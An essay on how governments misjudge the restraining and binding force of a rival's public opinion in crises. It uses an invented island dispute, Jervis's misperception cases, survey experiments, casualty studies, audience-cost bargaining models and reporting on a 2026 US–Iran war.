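# Misjudging how far a rival is constrained by public opinion: crises, wargames and AI developers

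## What it means to misjudge a rival's sensitivity to opinion

In an international crisis, each government has to guess what the other will do, which depends partly on the other side's public. Voters, newspapers and allies can make it hard for a leader to go to war or to back away from one. Political scientists have written a great deal about how domestic politics shapes behaviour in crises, and Schultz, in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, traced much of that interest to the claim that democracies do not fight wars with one another. A narrower question is how well leaders judge these pressures on a rival. Similarly, when an AI developer's system causes harm in public, the firm's rivals have to guess how far the outcry will change what it does next.

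Suppose two states, Velmark and Carra, claim the same small island, and Carra keeps a naval patrol around it. Velmark lands a company of marines and demands that the patrol leave. Velmark's cabinet knows from news reports that crowds in Carra's capital have marched against war, that six in ten voters oppose fighting over the island, and that an election is five weeks away. Carra's two main allies have also called for calm. The cabinet concludes that these pressures will keep Carra's prime minister from fighting, and it orders the marines to dig in. But she keeps the patrol in place, telling her ministers that the marchers would never have voted for her anyway and that the allies will eventually support her. A week later, the two navies exchange fire.

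Velmark's cabinet relied on two kinds of opinion. Domestic opinion means the views of a country's own public, as they reach its leaders through votes, protest, parties, the press or elites. World opinion means the views of foreign governments and publics, as they reach a leader through allies, sanctions, votes in international bodies or reputation. The cabinet read both correctly but misjudged the prime minister's opinion sensitivity, which is how much a decision-maker's choice changes when opinion changes. She would have done the same thing if the poll had shown two voters in ten against fighting instead of six, so her sensitivity was zero over that range. Opposition from nine in ten might have changed her decision.

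The cabinet's mistake was a false second-order belief, that is, a belief about what someone else believes or what constrains them. Jervis complained in *Deterrence and Perception* that statesmen rarely try to see their own actions through an adversary's eyes, and that they trust their beliefs about the other side's perceptions more than the evidence warrants. In one of his examples, Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension between the United States and Japan in 1907 and 1908, expecting Britain to restrain the Japanese. British officials thought the United States was the one that needed a warning, and Roosevelt ended up with less British cooperation than he had started with.

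Resolve is the willingness to accept harm rather than concede. Public opinion can make fighting more damaging for a leader, which pushes them towards conceding, or make conceding more damaging, which pushes them towards fighting.

### Restraining and binding

Public opinion has a restraining effect when it makes fighting or escalating more politically damaging, and a binding effect when it makes backing down more damaging. The same public can produce both, since a voter may oppose a war over the island and still despise a prime minister who hands it over. A poll with questions only about fighting will miss that hostility to giving up the island.

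Suppose Carra's prime minister rates the harm from losing the island at 6 and the harm from a naval clash at 5, before considering public opinion. She stands firm because a clash is less harmful. Antiwar feeling raises the harm from a clash by only 0.5, to 5.5, so she still stands firm. But Velmark's cabinet thinks it raises the harm by 3, to 8, and expects her to give up the island. The challenger has become too bold because it overrates how much public opinion restrains her.

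Now suppose that the island is worth only 4 to her and that antiwar feeling plays no part. A clash would mean a loss of 5, so she would rather give the island up. Nationalist anger at a retreat adds 0.5 to her loss from giving way, bringing it to 4.5, so she would still retreat. Velmark's cabinet thinks the anger adds 3, which would bring that loss to 7, so it expects her to fight and leaves the marines in barracks. Because it overrates the binding effect, the challenger is too cautious and forgoes an island it could have had.

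Underrating reverses both results. A cabinet that overlooked strong nationalist feeling in Carra would also be too bold, so a reckless landing is not enough to show whether ministers overestimated the marchers' influence or underestimated the nationalists'. Small errors may also have no effect. If the cabinet had put the restraining effect at 0.9 instead of 0.5, it would still have correctly predicted what the prime minister would do, despite the wrong estimate.

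The bold error is the better known of the two. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) considers confrontations in which both sides would prefer even surrender to war, and identifies the most obvious danger as the mistaken belief that the other side will retreat and that standing firm is therefore safe. Jervis added that once a government has taken a position, other members of the elite and the general public may become aroused, and retreat will then do the leader more damage at home than it would have earlier. (The theory of audience costs, the penalties leaders face for not carrying out a public threat or promise, concerns leaders who create this constraint on purpose.) An accurate estimate of a rival's constraints can therefore be out of date by the time anyone acts on it. American intelligence analysts saw a related difficulty in Korea in 1953. They thought the Communist side would probably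 accept an armistice if it saw clearly beforehand what refusal would bring, but that once American military action had begun, the Communists' prestige would be at stake and the choice would become much harder.

Jervis's concept of self-deterrence is a good model for the cautious error, although his main example concerns bombs, not voters. In the 1930s British planners overestimated by a factor of 25 the damage that each ton of German bombs would do. They worked largely from a handful of raids on London in the First World War, and nobody produced a competing estimate. They also thought the German air force meant to destroy British cities and could do it, when it existed mainly to support ground troops. Germany encouraged the fear, but British officials were mainly responsible for deterring Britain. A government that exaggerates how tightly a rival's public holds its leaders to a promise could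 deter itself in much the same way.

Such a government would leave little trace of having done so. If Velmark's marines stay in barracks, there is no crisis to write about. Jervis noted that historians and political scientists are drawn more to conflict than to peaceful dealings, and that little is known about how accurately states on good terms perceive each other. Any collection of famous crises is therefore likely to contain too many bold errors and too few cautious ones, which matters a good deal for a claim that leaders systematically err in one direction.

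### Other errors that end in the same surprise

Velmark's cabinet could have met the same unmoving patrol after a different mistake. Suppose the poll was wrong and most people in Carra wanted to fight. The cabinet might then have judged the prime minister's sensitivity to opinion correctly but misread the opinion itself. American officials made this kind of error when they misjudged the political climate in Cuba in April 1961, the month of the Bay of Pigs landing. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, suggested that the error owed less to wishful thinking than it seemed to. The officials held a theory that Communist governments are unpopular, and they saw what the theory led them to expect.

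Or the cabinet might have misread the prime minister's own resolve. If the island is worth 12 to her instead of 6, the marchers' restraining effect of 3 will not change her decision, even if it is real. American policy toward North Vietnam in the 1960s went wrong in roughly this way. As Jervis told it, officials in Washington worked hard to make their threats credible but misjudged how much the North valued reunification. The North was willing to fight the war they were threatening, so greater credibility would not have helped them.

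Military strength is another source of confusion. If Carra's ships are faster than Velmark's admirals think, the prime minister may expect to lose 2 from a clash, and she can stand firm without unusual courage or any indifference to voters. Jack Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) separates misperceptions of capabilities from misperceptions of intentions, because the two lead to war in different ways. But Levy also pointed out that nobody can assess a state's preference for war apart from its chances of winning and the losses it expects. An outside observer may therefore mistake a navy's strength for a prime minister's stubbornness.

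Participants' own accounts may not resolve this question. Jervis distinguished misreading a state's motives and goals from misreading the situation it faces, and found that it was often hard to tell afterwards which had happened. Sensitivity to opinion doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the public is part of a leader's situation, while the weight she gives it depends partly on her character and aims. Jervis also observed that decision-makers who are unpleasantly surprised usually conclude that they misread the other side's motives. Velmark's ministers would probably write in their memoirs that they had underestimated Carra's aggressiveness, and a historian who believed them would misclassify the error.

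The general literature on misperception doesn't predict Velmark's mistake either, and if anything it predicts the opposite one. Jervis concluded that decision-makers pay too little attention to the constraints and pressures on their opponents, and he proposed in an earlier article that they see other governments as more united, disciplined and coordinated than those governments are. If this holds for public opinion, leaders should more often underrate than overrate the restraint that a rival's public imposes. Jervis supported both propositions with well-chosen cases rather than counts, so they give us little more than a reason to keep the question open.

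### What counts as evidence

To show that one side misjudged its rival's sensitivity to public opinion, a historian needs evidence of what that side believed, separate evidence of how constrained the rival was, and a reason to think the belief affected that side's choice. The outcome of the crisis cannot substitute for any of these.

The outcome of one crisis does not show whether a cabinet misjudged its rival's sensitivity to opinion. Suppose an adviser had told Velmark's cabinet that there was an 80 per cent chance of public pressure forcing the rival prime minister to withdraw, and she stayed. Even if the adviser's figure was exactly right, she would stay one time in five. Jervis likewise argued that one failure does not show that a forecast of nine in ten was wrong. Three refusals in three independent crises, each with the same 80 per cent forecast, would be stronger evidence that the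 forecast was wrong. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than one in a hundred. But political crises are seldom similar enough for anyone to do this sum. A retreat would not show that the forecast was right either. The prime minister might have withdrawn because an ally paid her to, or because her ships had engine trouble, and the cabinet would have gone on believing that protests could sway her.

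Accuracy is also separate from good reasoning. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, was right about Hitler very early, and said he simply knew the Germans better than the military men who disagreed with him. Jervis doubted that Vansittart had reasoned better or had more evidence than they did. He had argued twenty years earlier that the view that later proves wrong may even have had more evidence behind it at the time. Saying that Velmark's cabinet misjudged Carra means that its belief did not match the constraint on the prime minister. The ministers may still have drawn a sensible conclusion from the evidence they had.

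It is hard to establish what a leader believed. Leaders say things for effect, and some form a clear view only after they have acted, to fit what they did. Edward Grey and Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the British foreign secretary and the German chancellor in 1914, both made famous gloomy predictions about the coming war, but Jervis thought it unclear whether either man was stating a considered judgment. Private papers from before the decision are better evidence than speeches or memoirs.

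Exercises are another source of recorded beliefs. A politico-military game is a wargame in which teams play governments and make both political and military decisions. Blue plays one's own side, Red plays the adversary, and Control, a group of umpires, supplies the rest of the world. The Hoover Institution holds the record of one such game, the Sigma game on Vietnam of April 1964. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes one exercise in which a member of Control sat in on the teams' meetings and wrote down the arguments for each decision, along with the minority views that were rejected. Few cabinets keep such notes, but the notes cannot show how much public opinion would have constrained a real leader.

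Evidence about the rival's constraint has to come from the rival's side, and its date matters. The prime minister's remark to her ministers about the marchers is suitable evidence, but a poll taken in Carra after the landing is not, because people who opposed war before the landing may want the island back afterwards. Levy warned of this problem with misperceptions of hostility, which can provoke the behaviour that later seems to confirm or refute them, and insisted that analysts carefully define the period a belief applies to before calling it false. But Jervis thinks states' intentions may be impossible to determine even with every relevant document open for inspection, and a leader's private fear of the voters is not obviously easier to establish.

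A false belief often does not change a government's decision, because the government would have acted the same way without it. Germany's leaders mistakenly hoped in July 1914 that Britain would stay neutral, but Jervis suspected that they would have gone to war even knowing that they would face Britain, France and Russia together. He reached a similar conclusion about Japan in 1941. Its leaders wrongly expected the United States to fight a limited war and lose it, but they saw giving up control of China as equivalent to national ruin and did not need to expect victory to attack.

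A decision can also shape the beliefs that seem to justify it. Jervis argued that a leader who comes to see a policy as necessary is likely to convince himself that it can succeed and that his opponents will eventually give way. The British bombing estimates partly fit this pattern. They suited the air force, which owed its independence to the idea of strategic bombing, as well as both the supporters and the opponents of appeasement. Velmark's ministers might likewise have decided to take the island for other reasons and only then come to believe that the marchers in Carra mattered so much. A memorandum predicting that Carra's public would force a retreat is therefore much better evidence that this belief influenced the decision if it predates the order to land.

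## How far public opinion restrains leaders from using force

Velmark's cabinet overestimated how much voters and allies could restrain Carra's prime minister. Famous wars are a poor way to measure that restraint on real leaders. Leaders tend to avoid wars that they expect voters to punish, so a disproportionate share of unpopular wars are started by leaders who cared little about public opinion or thought they could change it.

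### Experiments on legislators and voters

Researchers can get round this problem by changing only what politicians believe about public opinion. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, did this with current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. In their scenario, ten armed terrorists come out of a tunnel near the Lebanese border, planning to seize hostages. Israeli troops catch some of them, and the rest escape into Lebanon. The government is considering an attack on the terrorists' bases there, and its security advisers are divided. Some legislators, picked at random, read that more than 75 per cent of voters wanted the attack, while the others read that more than 75 per cent opposed it. Those who read that the public was in favour were more willing to attack.

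The legislators also rated how likely a government was to drop in the polls, lose seats or fall if it went to war against the public's wishes or refused a war the public wanted. They expected defying the public to hurt the government politically.

According to the *Supplementary Information* to the study, only 87 of the 288 people invited took part. About three-quarters of the participants had left the Knesset, and left-wing parties were overrepresented at the expense of religious and Arab ones. But 43 per cent had been ministers or deputy ministers, so the sample was unusually close to the people who make such decisions. The bigger limitation is that the scenario gave public opinion a good chance to matter, because the majority was lopsided and the experts were split. The result shows that opinion can move politicians, but a 55 to 45 public split might move them much less if military advisers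 were united against the majority.

The same researchers tested whether voters choose leaders for their security policies. They showed Israelis pairs of invented parties, and Americans pairs of invented candidates, with randomly varied policies and personal traits. Security policy influenced the choice about as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than gender, race or experience. Voters may therefore restrain a government years before a crisis by electing someone who dislikes war. Public pressure would not need to change that leader's mind during the crisis, so a foreign government looking for signs of such pressure would see none.

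Voters don't always favour restraint, however. Tomz and Weeks (2013) pointed out in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* that democracies avoid war mainly with other democracies, which a general public dislike of war can't explain. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a scenario in which Iran had started a war and killed more than 10,000 American service members. Preble (2017) reported in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* that at least 59 per cent would have backed a president who killed 100,000 Iranian civilians in an air strike, nuclear or conventional, to avoid a ground invasion. Preble suspected that the answers depended heavily on Iran having struck first.

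### Casualties and the expectation of success

The best-known estimate of how war reduces a government's support comes from the political scientist John Mueller, who compared polls from Korea and Vietnam. Lorell and Kelley (1985) summarised his result in *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War*, a RAND Corporation study: support fell by about 15 points each time total American casualties rose tenfold. The same number of casualties therefore reduces support more early in a war than later. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 casualties would lower support by about 4.5 points (15 × log₁₀ 2), and going from 30,000 to 31,000 would lower it by about 0.2.

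Support for the Korean war stood at 66 per cent in August 1950 and had fallen 27 points by December, after China entered the war. Support for the Vietnam war fell more slowly, from 61 per cent in August 1965 to 28 per cent by May 1971. Mueller argued that support fell faster in Korea because casualties accumulated faster there.

But a casualty total can only rise, as can the length of a war, the money spent on it and the public's frustration, so falling support will correlate fairly well with all of them. Samuel Kernell instead used monthly casualties, which can also fall, and still found a correlation of −0.68 with Harry Truman's popularity during the Korean War.

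Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler thought that this literature misjudged the public, and argued that Americans will tolerate rising deaths as long as they expect to win. They cited George W. Bush's approval rating during the Iraq war. It rose during the invasion, fell as deaths mounted during the occupation, and then hovered around 50 per cent after the handover of sovereignty, although soldiers kept dying at the same rate.

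Louis Klarevas attacked the argument in an exchange with Reifler and Gelpi, *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War* (2006). He objected that a president's overall rating also reflects petrol prices and hurricanes. He also found that in several polls from late 2005 to mid-2006, between 54 and 60 per cent of Americans still expected to win or succeed in Iraq, while about 60 per cent disapproved of Bush's handling of the war. Klarevas also criticised how Feaver and Gelpi had reported an earlier survey, in which they asked how many American deaths would be acceptable to stop Iraq acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They had publicised the average answer, about 30,000, although the median was 500. Klarevas was right to prefer the median, because a few enormous answers can raise an average far above the typical voter's answer.

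The two sides were partly measuring different things. *Iraq the Vote* (Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, 2007) found that people's tolerance for casualties depended mainly on whether they expected the war to succeed, but that their votes in 2004 depended more on whether they thought the war was right. Someone can expect victory and still want to punish the president who started the war. A rival government trying to predict that president's behaviour should therefore care more about whether the public thinks the war is right than about how many casualties it will tolerate.

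The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 shows how little public opposition to a war depends on casualties. Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, reviewed polls from the war's first two months. Approval ranged from 40 to 50 per cent in the first days and had dropped to 31 per cent in one series of polls by late April. After three weeks, 59 per cent thought using force had been the wrong decision. Only 27 per cent believed Washington had tried hard enough at diplomacy first.

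### How opinion reached President Johnson

Lorell and Kelley also asked whether falling support changed what the president did. They interviewed 13 senior officials of the Vietnam period, among them Robert McNamara, Dean Rusk and George Ball. In the spring and summer of 1965, when Lyndon Johnson was deciding how many troops to send, his advisers discussed how casualties might affect support for the war, but these worries had little or no effect on the pace of the build-up. Fear of China's reaction mattered more. Johnson also wanted to protect his domestic programme in Congress, and he feared that the American right would push him to escalate further than he wanted, so part of the domestic pressure was for more force.

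By 1967 a growing number of officials, especially civilians in the Defense Department, saw casualties as a major reason for the war's declining popularity. After the Communist Tet offensive of early 1968, falling support became decisive, and Johnson moved to stabilise the war and seek a settlement. The interviews took place in 1982, after the war had been lost, and officials may have misremembered how worried they had been. Even so, the change was large enough that a foreign government that correctly estimated Johnson's sensitivity to opinion in 1965 would have been badly wrong if it had relied on the same estimate three years later.

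### Elections, legislatures, elites and protest

Elections are voters' most direct means of restraining a leader, but they happen only on certain dates. In September 2026, *Trump aides, fearing a midterm rout, push to keep Iran war 'quiet'* (The Straits Times, 2026) described a White House effort to avoid escalation before the congressional elections of 3 November. Four sources said that officials would consider stepping up military action afterwards. On 8 October, Donald Trump publicly ruled out strikes before the vote (Ravid, *Trump rules out Iran strikes before midterms*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon was sending a third aircraft-carrier group to the region, due to arrive at the end of November (Salon, *Trump leans into Iran war, admits it could cost Republicans the midterms*, 2026). Up to that point, the election had delayed a possible attack, but there was little sign that it had changed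 the president's aims. *Trump Shows He Understands the Iran War Is Unpopular* (Political Wire, 2026) quoted CNN's assessment that Iran had hurt Trump politically but had not forced him to retreat.

Trump told the Saudi crown prince on 31 October that he planned to attack Iran after the midterm elections. The Republicans then lost both houses of Congress, and within two weeks of that conversation he was telling advisers that he might hold off, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump tells advisers he may hold off on Iran attacks* (2026). He later put off any decision until the new year. HeadTopics' *Trump Delays Iran Strikes Past January Amid Midterm Fallout* (2026) reported him saying that he wouldn't have changed course even if he had foreseen the result, but few presidents would admit otherwise. The defeat may have restrained him more than the prospect of it had. But American intelligence agencies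 were also telling him that the blockade and sanctions were working, which was a reason to wait whatever the voters thought.

Opposition to a war also competes with voters' other concerns. According to Outlook India's *US Midterms 2026* (2026), about 60 per cent of voters thought the attack on Iran had been wrong, but only about a third called the war crucial to their vote, fewer than named the cost of living. The war and the cost of living are hard to separate, since the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had pushed up the price of petrol.

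A legislature can refuse money or permission for a war if enough of its members want to. A poll in early November found that 71 per cent of Americans, including 51 per cent of Republicans, wanted Congress to pass a law ending the conflict. But the Senate, which Republicans still controlled until January, rejected a measure to curb the conflict. A foreign ministry that relied only on the poll would have expected the measure to pass.

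Coalition partners can be an even bigger obstacle, because a small party may be able to bring down a government that follows the majority. In the autumn of 2025, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel at War* reported that 66 per cent of Israelis thought it was time to end the war in Gaza, up 13 points in a year. Benjamin Netanyahu's government depended on far-right parties that had threatened to leave if he ended the war. A ceasefire came that October, under heavy American pressure.

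Members of the elite who break with a leader can convey public opinion to the government and also change it. In 1968 many prominent Americans concluded that the public would no longer bear the burden of the war in Vietnam, and their view influenced Johnson in a way that a poll might not have. After the 2026 elections Vice President JD Vance blamed the Iran war for his party's defeat, though as a possible presidential candidate he had his own reasons to distance himself from it. Soldiers' perceived views can also affect public opinion. *Do Soldiers Get a Say?*, an article on France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, found that support for an operation depended significantly on whether people thought the troops favoured it.

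Street protest is the easiest of these pressures for a foreigner to see, but its effect is the hardest to measure. The Knesset experiment always mentioned demonstrations together with a 75 per cent majority and letters to representatives, so its results can't show whether protests add to the effect of a poll. Timing can help rule out a protest as the cause of a decision. For example, demonstrators marched in Madrid against the Iran war on 21 March 2026, nearly three weeks after Spain had refused to support the attack.

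### Allies and other governments

Spain's refusal is a good test of how much an ally can restrain a war by withholding its bases. Spain closed the jointly run bases at Rota and Morón to operations against Iran, and Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez told parliament that his government had rejected every related flight plan, including those for refuelling aircraft (The Aviationist, *Spain Continues to Deny Airspace*, 2026). Italy also turned away American planes from one of its bases (Axios, *Trump attacks allies, signals Iran war may end without opening Hormuz*, 2026).

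The US attacks on Iran continued after Spain refused the use of its bases. Reuters' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026) reported that 15 American aircraft left the Spanish bases, at least seven of which landed at Ramstein in Germany. Britain also refused at first, then allowed the US to use its bases for "collective self-defence". One ally's refusal forces an attacker to take a longer route, but is unlikely to stop a war while other allies let it use their bases. If Germany and Britain had refused as firmly as Spain, the effect might have been much larger.

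Economic pressure from an ally can restrain leaders more than public opinion does. In November 1956 the UN General Assembly voted 64 to 5 for a ceasefire in Egypt, where Britain, France and Israel had attacked. Britain stopped fighting four days later, with the pound under pressure and the United States refusing financial help. The vote alone would probably have achieved little, since Britain had already vetoed a Security Council resolution and carried on.

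UN Security Council votes can also influence leaders indirectly, by changing opinion among their own public, which may matter even to leaders who don't care about the Council itself. In survey experiments, Americans' support for an intervention was six to ten percentage points higher when the Council backed it unanimously than when it approved it over some members' dissent.

The effect of reputation is harder to observe, because a leader who fears losing other governments' trust can easily say he is holding back out of generosity. Trump said in November 2026 that he was handling Iran "a bit more civilly" at the request of countries he wanted to protect. The leaders of Saudi Arabia and Turkey had urged him not to resume attacks. Their appeals came just as he was losing Congress, so nobody outside the White House can say how much the appeals contributed to the delay.

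### Whether leaders follow opinion or shape it

Leaders also shape public opinion. If they can persuade the public to want a war, a poll taken beforehand is a poor guide to how free they are to use force. Hurley (2026), in *Does U.S. public opinion support President Trump on the war in Iran?*, argued that presidents persuade best before the fighting starts. George H.W. Bush spent months building a coalition and preparing Americans for the Gulf War of 1991. His son's administration campaigned for six months before invading Iraq in 2003, and public support held for nearly a year afterwards.

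Trump skipped this groundwork, and Ramsay and Gallagher found no point in the first two months when his administration's actions or explanations raised support for the war. Hurley also noted that a rally behind the president depends on backing from prominent people in both parties, which is rare in a country as polarised as the United States.

The Knesset experiment and Johnson's change of course in 1968 are the better evidence that politicians follow public opinion. Neither contradicts Hurley, since the legislators had no chance to persuade anyone and Johnson had been trying to persuade the public for three years. In the American cases, presidents had the most room to shape opinion before a war and were more likely to give way to it once the war had gone on for some time. But the Iran war began without majority support, so failing to persuade the public doesn't necessarily stop a president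 from attacking.

It is also unclear which opinion a leader would follow. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) described a November survey in which 45 per cent approved of "the U.S. military actions" against Iran. In another poll that month, only 26 per cent approved of Trump's handling of Iran. The first survey also found that 55 per cent favoured expanding air and naval operations, but only 34 per cent supported sending a large ground force. Because the war was unpopular, a rival might have expected the public to punish further escalation. That could have been quite wrong about more bombing, but it would have been a reasonable expectation about an invasion.

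### Autocracies

Some dictators can be removed from power even though they face no competitive elections. Jessica Weeks, in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), argued that a dictator's willingness to use force depends on whether the people around him can remove him and what they think of war. Where a civilian leader answers to senior party officials, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin, they can punish him for a costly failure. Weeks found that such regimes started conflicts about as rarely as democracies did. A ruler like Saddam Hussein, who personally controlled appointments and the security services, had much less to fear from his subordinates. In a military junta, the people who can remove the leader are officers, who are more inclined than civilians to think force necessary.

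The difference seems to lie in how much power citizens have over their leaders, rather than in what they want. In *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2018), Mark Bell and Kai Quek found in a survey experiment that Chinese citizens, like Western publics, were less willing to use force against a democracy than against an autocracy. But Chinese citizens have no easy way to punish a leader who ignores them.

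Repression makes this even harder, and it hides public opinion. In March 2022 Russia made spreading "false information" about its armed forces punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub (2022) asked some Russians directly whether they supported the war in Ukraine and asked others only how many items on a list they supported, so that nobody had to reveal a view on any single item. Support was 71 per cent when people were asked directly and about 61 per cent by the list method. An observer who relied on the direct answers would have overestimated support for the war, though even the lower figure is a clear majority.

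Propaganda can also weaken the binding effect of public opinion. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) found that Chinese respondents approved more of restraint in territorial disputes when the government justified it by promising success later. A government that controls the news can make this promise with little risk of being contradicted.

### Officials who misread their own publics

Even a leader may not know how much the public will tolerate. Johnson assumed in 1965 that Americans would bear whatever burden defending South Vietnam required. His officials told Lorell and Kelley that they had thought support was very high and the cause important enough to keep it high, and that they had never expected so many casualties. Polls that summer did show high support, but Ball had warned the officials that it would fall as casualties mounted, as it had in Korea, and they largely ignored him.

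Officials can make the opposite mistake. In *Misreading the Public* (1999), Steven Kull and I.M. Destler found that American policymakers in the 1990s widely believed the public wanted to withdraw from the world, when polls showed that majorities favoured staying engaged, including through the United Nations. The problem goes beyond foreign policy. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) surveyed thousands of American state politicians and found that politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were.

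A foreign government therefore has to estimate how the rival leader expects her voters to react, and she may be wrong about them. Someone who foresaw in 1965 how Americans would react to a long war, and assumed that Johnson foresaw it too, would have expected him to hold back his troops.

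## How public commitments make backing down costly

Carra's prime minister did nothing before the landing to correct Velmark's view of her. Had she promised on television never to give up the island, retreating would have meant publicly breaking her word, and Velmark's cabinet might not have sent its marines. Such a promise works only if voters would punish her for breaking it and the other government believes they would.

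### Giving up the freedom to retreat

Being able to give way can be a weakness in bargaining, because a rival who knows about it may simply wait. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a man who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He would gain $1,000 even if he paid $19,000, and a seller who knows this can hold out for that price. So the man makes a legally binding bet that he must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off than not buying. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept that price, and the buyer never pays the forfeit.

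The bet helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it and believes it. Otherwise the seller will keep asking for $19,000, and the sale will fall through even though both men wanted it. A seller who knows about the bet might pay the other party a small sum to cancel it, but that is much harder if the buyer has bet with a crowd. A promise to millions of voters may therefore bind a leader more firmly than a private contract could.

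Schelling thought that negotiators often use public opinion to make it harder for themselves to concede. Union officials who want $2 an hour may persuade their members that the company can afford it, and that any negotiator who settles for much less is incompetent. The managers then face negotiators who could lose their positions by accepting $1.60. Schelling thought governments did something similar before international talks, by making public statements that stir up opinion against any concession. This tactic requires publicity, because voters have to know both what their leader demanded and what she settled for. A government without a comparable public therefore has a reason to insist on secret talks.

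Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he thought of the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of a book on game theory, and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Jervis (2016) writes in *Thomas C. Schelling*, a memoir of his former mentor, that earlier scholars had noticed that governments sometimes took public positions that were hard to abandon, but had attributed this to error or emotion.

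The tactic is dangerous when both sides use it. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by post in a culture where a signed offer is final. If both sign before the other's letter arrives, neither can give way. In the model in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, war likewise becomes possible once two governments both use public promises to gain leverage, even if they know everything about each other's strength and aims.

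A rival may also overestimate how binding a commitment is. At the Vienna summit of 1961, Nikita Khrushchev told John F. Kennedy that he could not abandon his pledge to sign a peace treaty with East Germany and drive the Western powers out of Berlin. Jervis wrote that Kennedy took this very seriously and was willing to make substantial concessions. Khrushchev dropped the demand after the Cuban missile crisis, so the pledge had not bound him as tightly as he said. Jervis added that such examples are easy to find, but that nobody had systematically studied how often leaders claim to be bound in this way. He also suspected that some leaders used the tactic because Schelling had persuaded them to.

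Commitments can weaken when someone finds a good excuse for breaking them. Schelling noted that a negotiator who has decided to concede needs a way to make the concession look consistent with what he said before, and that his opponent can help him find one. If Carra's prime minister had promised that no foreign soldier would remain on the island, Velmark could replace its marines with meteorologists, and she could say she had kept her word. Velmark could also use this tactic against her by making it less clear what she had promised. That could make it harder for her voters to tell whether she had broken the promise, and she would then have less reason to fight.

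### Why the side with the stricter public holds out

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon built these ideas into a mathematical model of a crisis. Two states want the same prize, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate. If either attacks, the war harms both. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the leader who retreated incurs an audience cost that has been growing since the public confrontation began.

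Fearon distinguished this audience cost from the harm of losing the prize itself, which is the same whenever a leader backs down. Carra's nationalists would punish the prime minister for losing the island even if she had never mentioned it. The audience cost is the extra punishment she brings on herself by taking a public stand first, so it is only part of how public opinion constrains her.

*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) sets out the rules of the model, and some invented figures show how they work. Suppose the island is worth 10 to each state, and each would lose 6 in a war and nothing by withdrawing quietly on the first day. Carra has a strict public, and its leader's audience cost rises by 2 a day. Velmark's rises by 1 a day. After three days, Carra's prime minister would lose 6 by backing down, as much as in a war, and from then on she would rather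 fight than retreat. Velmark will not reach that point until the sixth day. It backs down on the third day, losing 3, because it knows that Carra will no longer retreat.

But Velmark's cabinet can work all this out on the first day. It gains nothing by waiting until the third, so it backs down immediately and avoids any punishment from its public. Carra gets the island because its public would have punished a retreat more severely than Velmark's would have, even though that punishment never happens.

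Real crises last longer because governments don't know everything about each other. In Fearon's full model, each state knows its own cost of war but not its rival's, so both may escalate to see whether the other will back down. A leader who dreads war is more likely to do so, and so the longer a rival holds out, the more willing to fight it looks. If both publics lock their leaders in before either side has learned enough, the result is war. Fearon found that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Military strength and the value of the prize have no direct effect once the crisis has started, because both governments already considered what they knew about them when they decided to enter it.

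Özyurt showed that, even in theory, a more punishing public can be a disadvantage. He assumed that some leaders will never back down, perhaps because they are sure their parliament would reject a retreat, and that other leaders can gain by imitating them. Each side then keeps waiting only if the chance of the rival quitting makes up for another day's audience cost. Carra's cost rises twice as fast as Velmark's, so Carra will wait only if it expects Velmark to quit at a rate of about 20 per cent a day at the start, while Velmark needs a rate of only 10 per cent from Carra. These rates already allow for the possibility that the rival is the stubborn kind and will never quit. Each day that Velmark holds out is therefore stronger evidence of stubbornness than a day of Carra holding out, and Velmark gains a reputation for it sooner. With the figures above, this outweighs Carra's stricter public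 if each side starts out more than 62.5 per cent sure that the other is the stubborn kind.

Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated audience costs for each country, whereas most earlier work had used democracy scores as a stand-in. They found that higher audience costs lead a country to start more conflicts. This fits Schelling's argument, since a government that can bind itself to a position has more to gain from making demands.

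### Tying hands and sinking costs

A leader can also show determination by spending money or moving troops. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished between tying hands, where a leader creates a penalty she suffers only if she fails to follow through, and sinking costs, where she spends resources immediately, whatever happens later.

In the earlier version where Carra's prime minister rates the harm from losing the island at 4 and the harm from a clash at 5, she would retreat if she had made no promise. To commit herself, she promises on television to keep the island. Breaking that promise would add 2 to the harm from retreating, bringing it to 6, so she would now fight. If Velmark understands this and withdraws, she keeps the island and the promise does her no harm. If Velmark stays, she fights and suffers a harm of 5, rather than the 4 she would have suffered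 by retreating without having made the promise.

Now suppose she makes no promise and instead sends the fleet to the island, at a cost of 2. A retreat would bring her total loss to 6 and a clash would bring it to 7. She still prefers to retreat, because she has spent the 2 either way. Sending the fleet can help her only by convincing Velmark that she wanted to fight all along, and it is poor evidence of that, because a leader who had no intention of fighting would also spend 2 to save an island worth 4.

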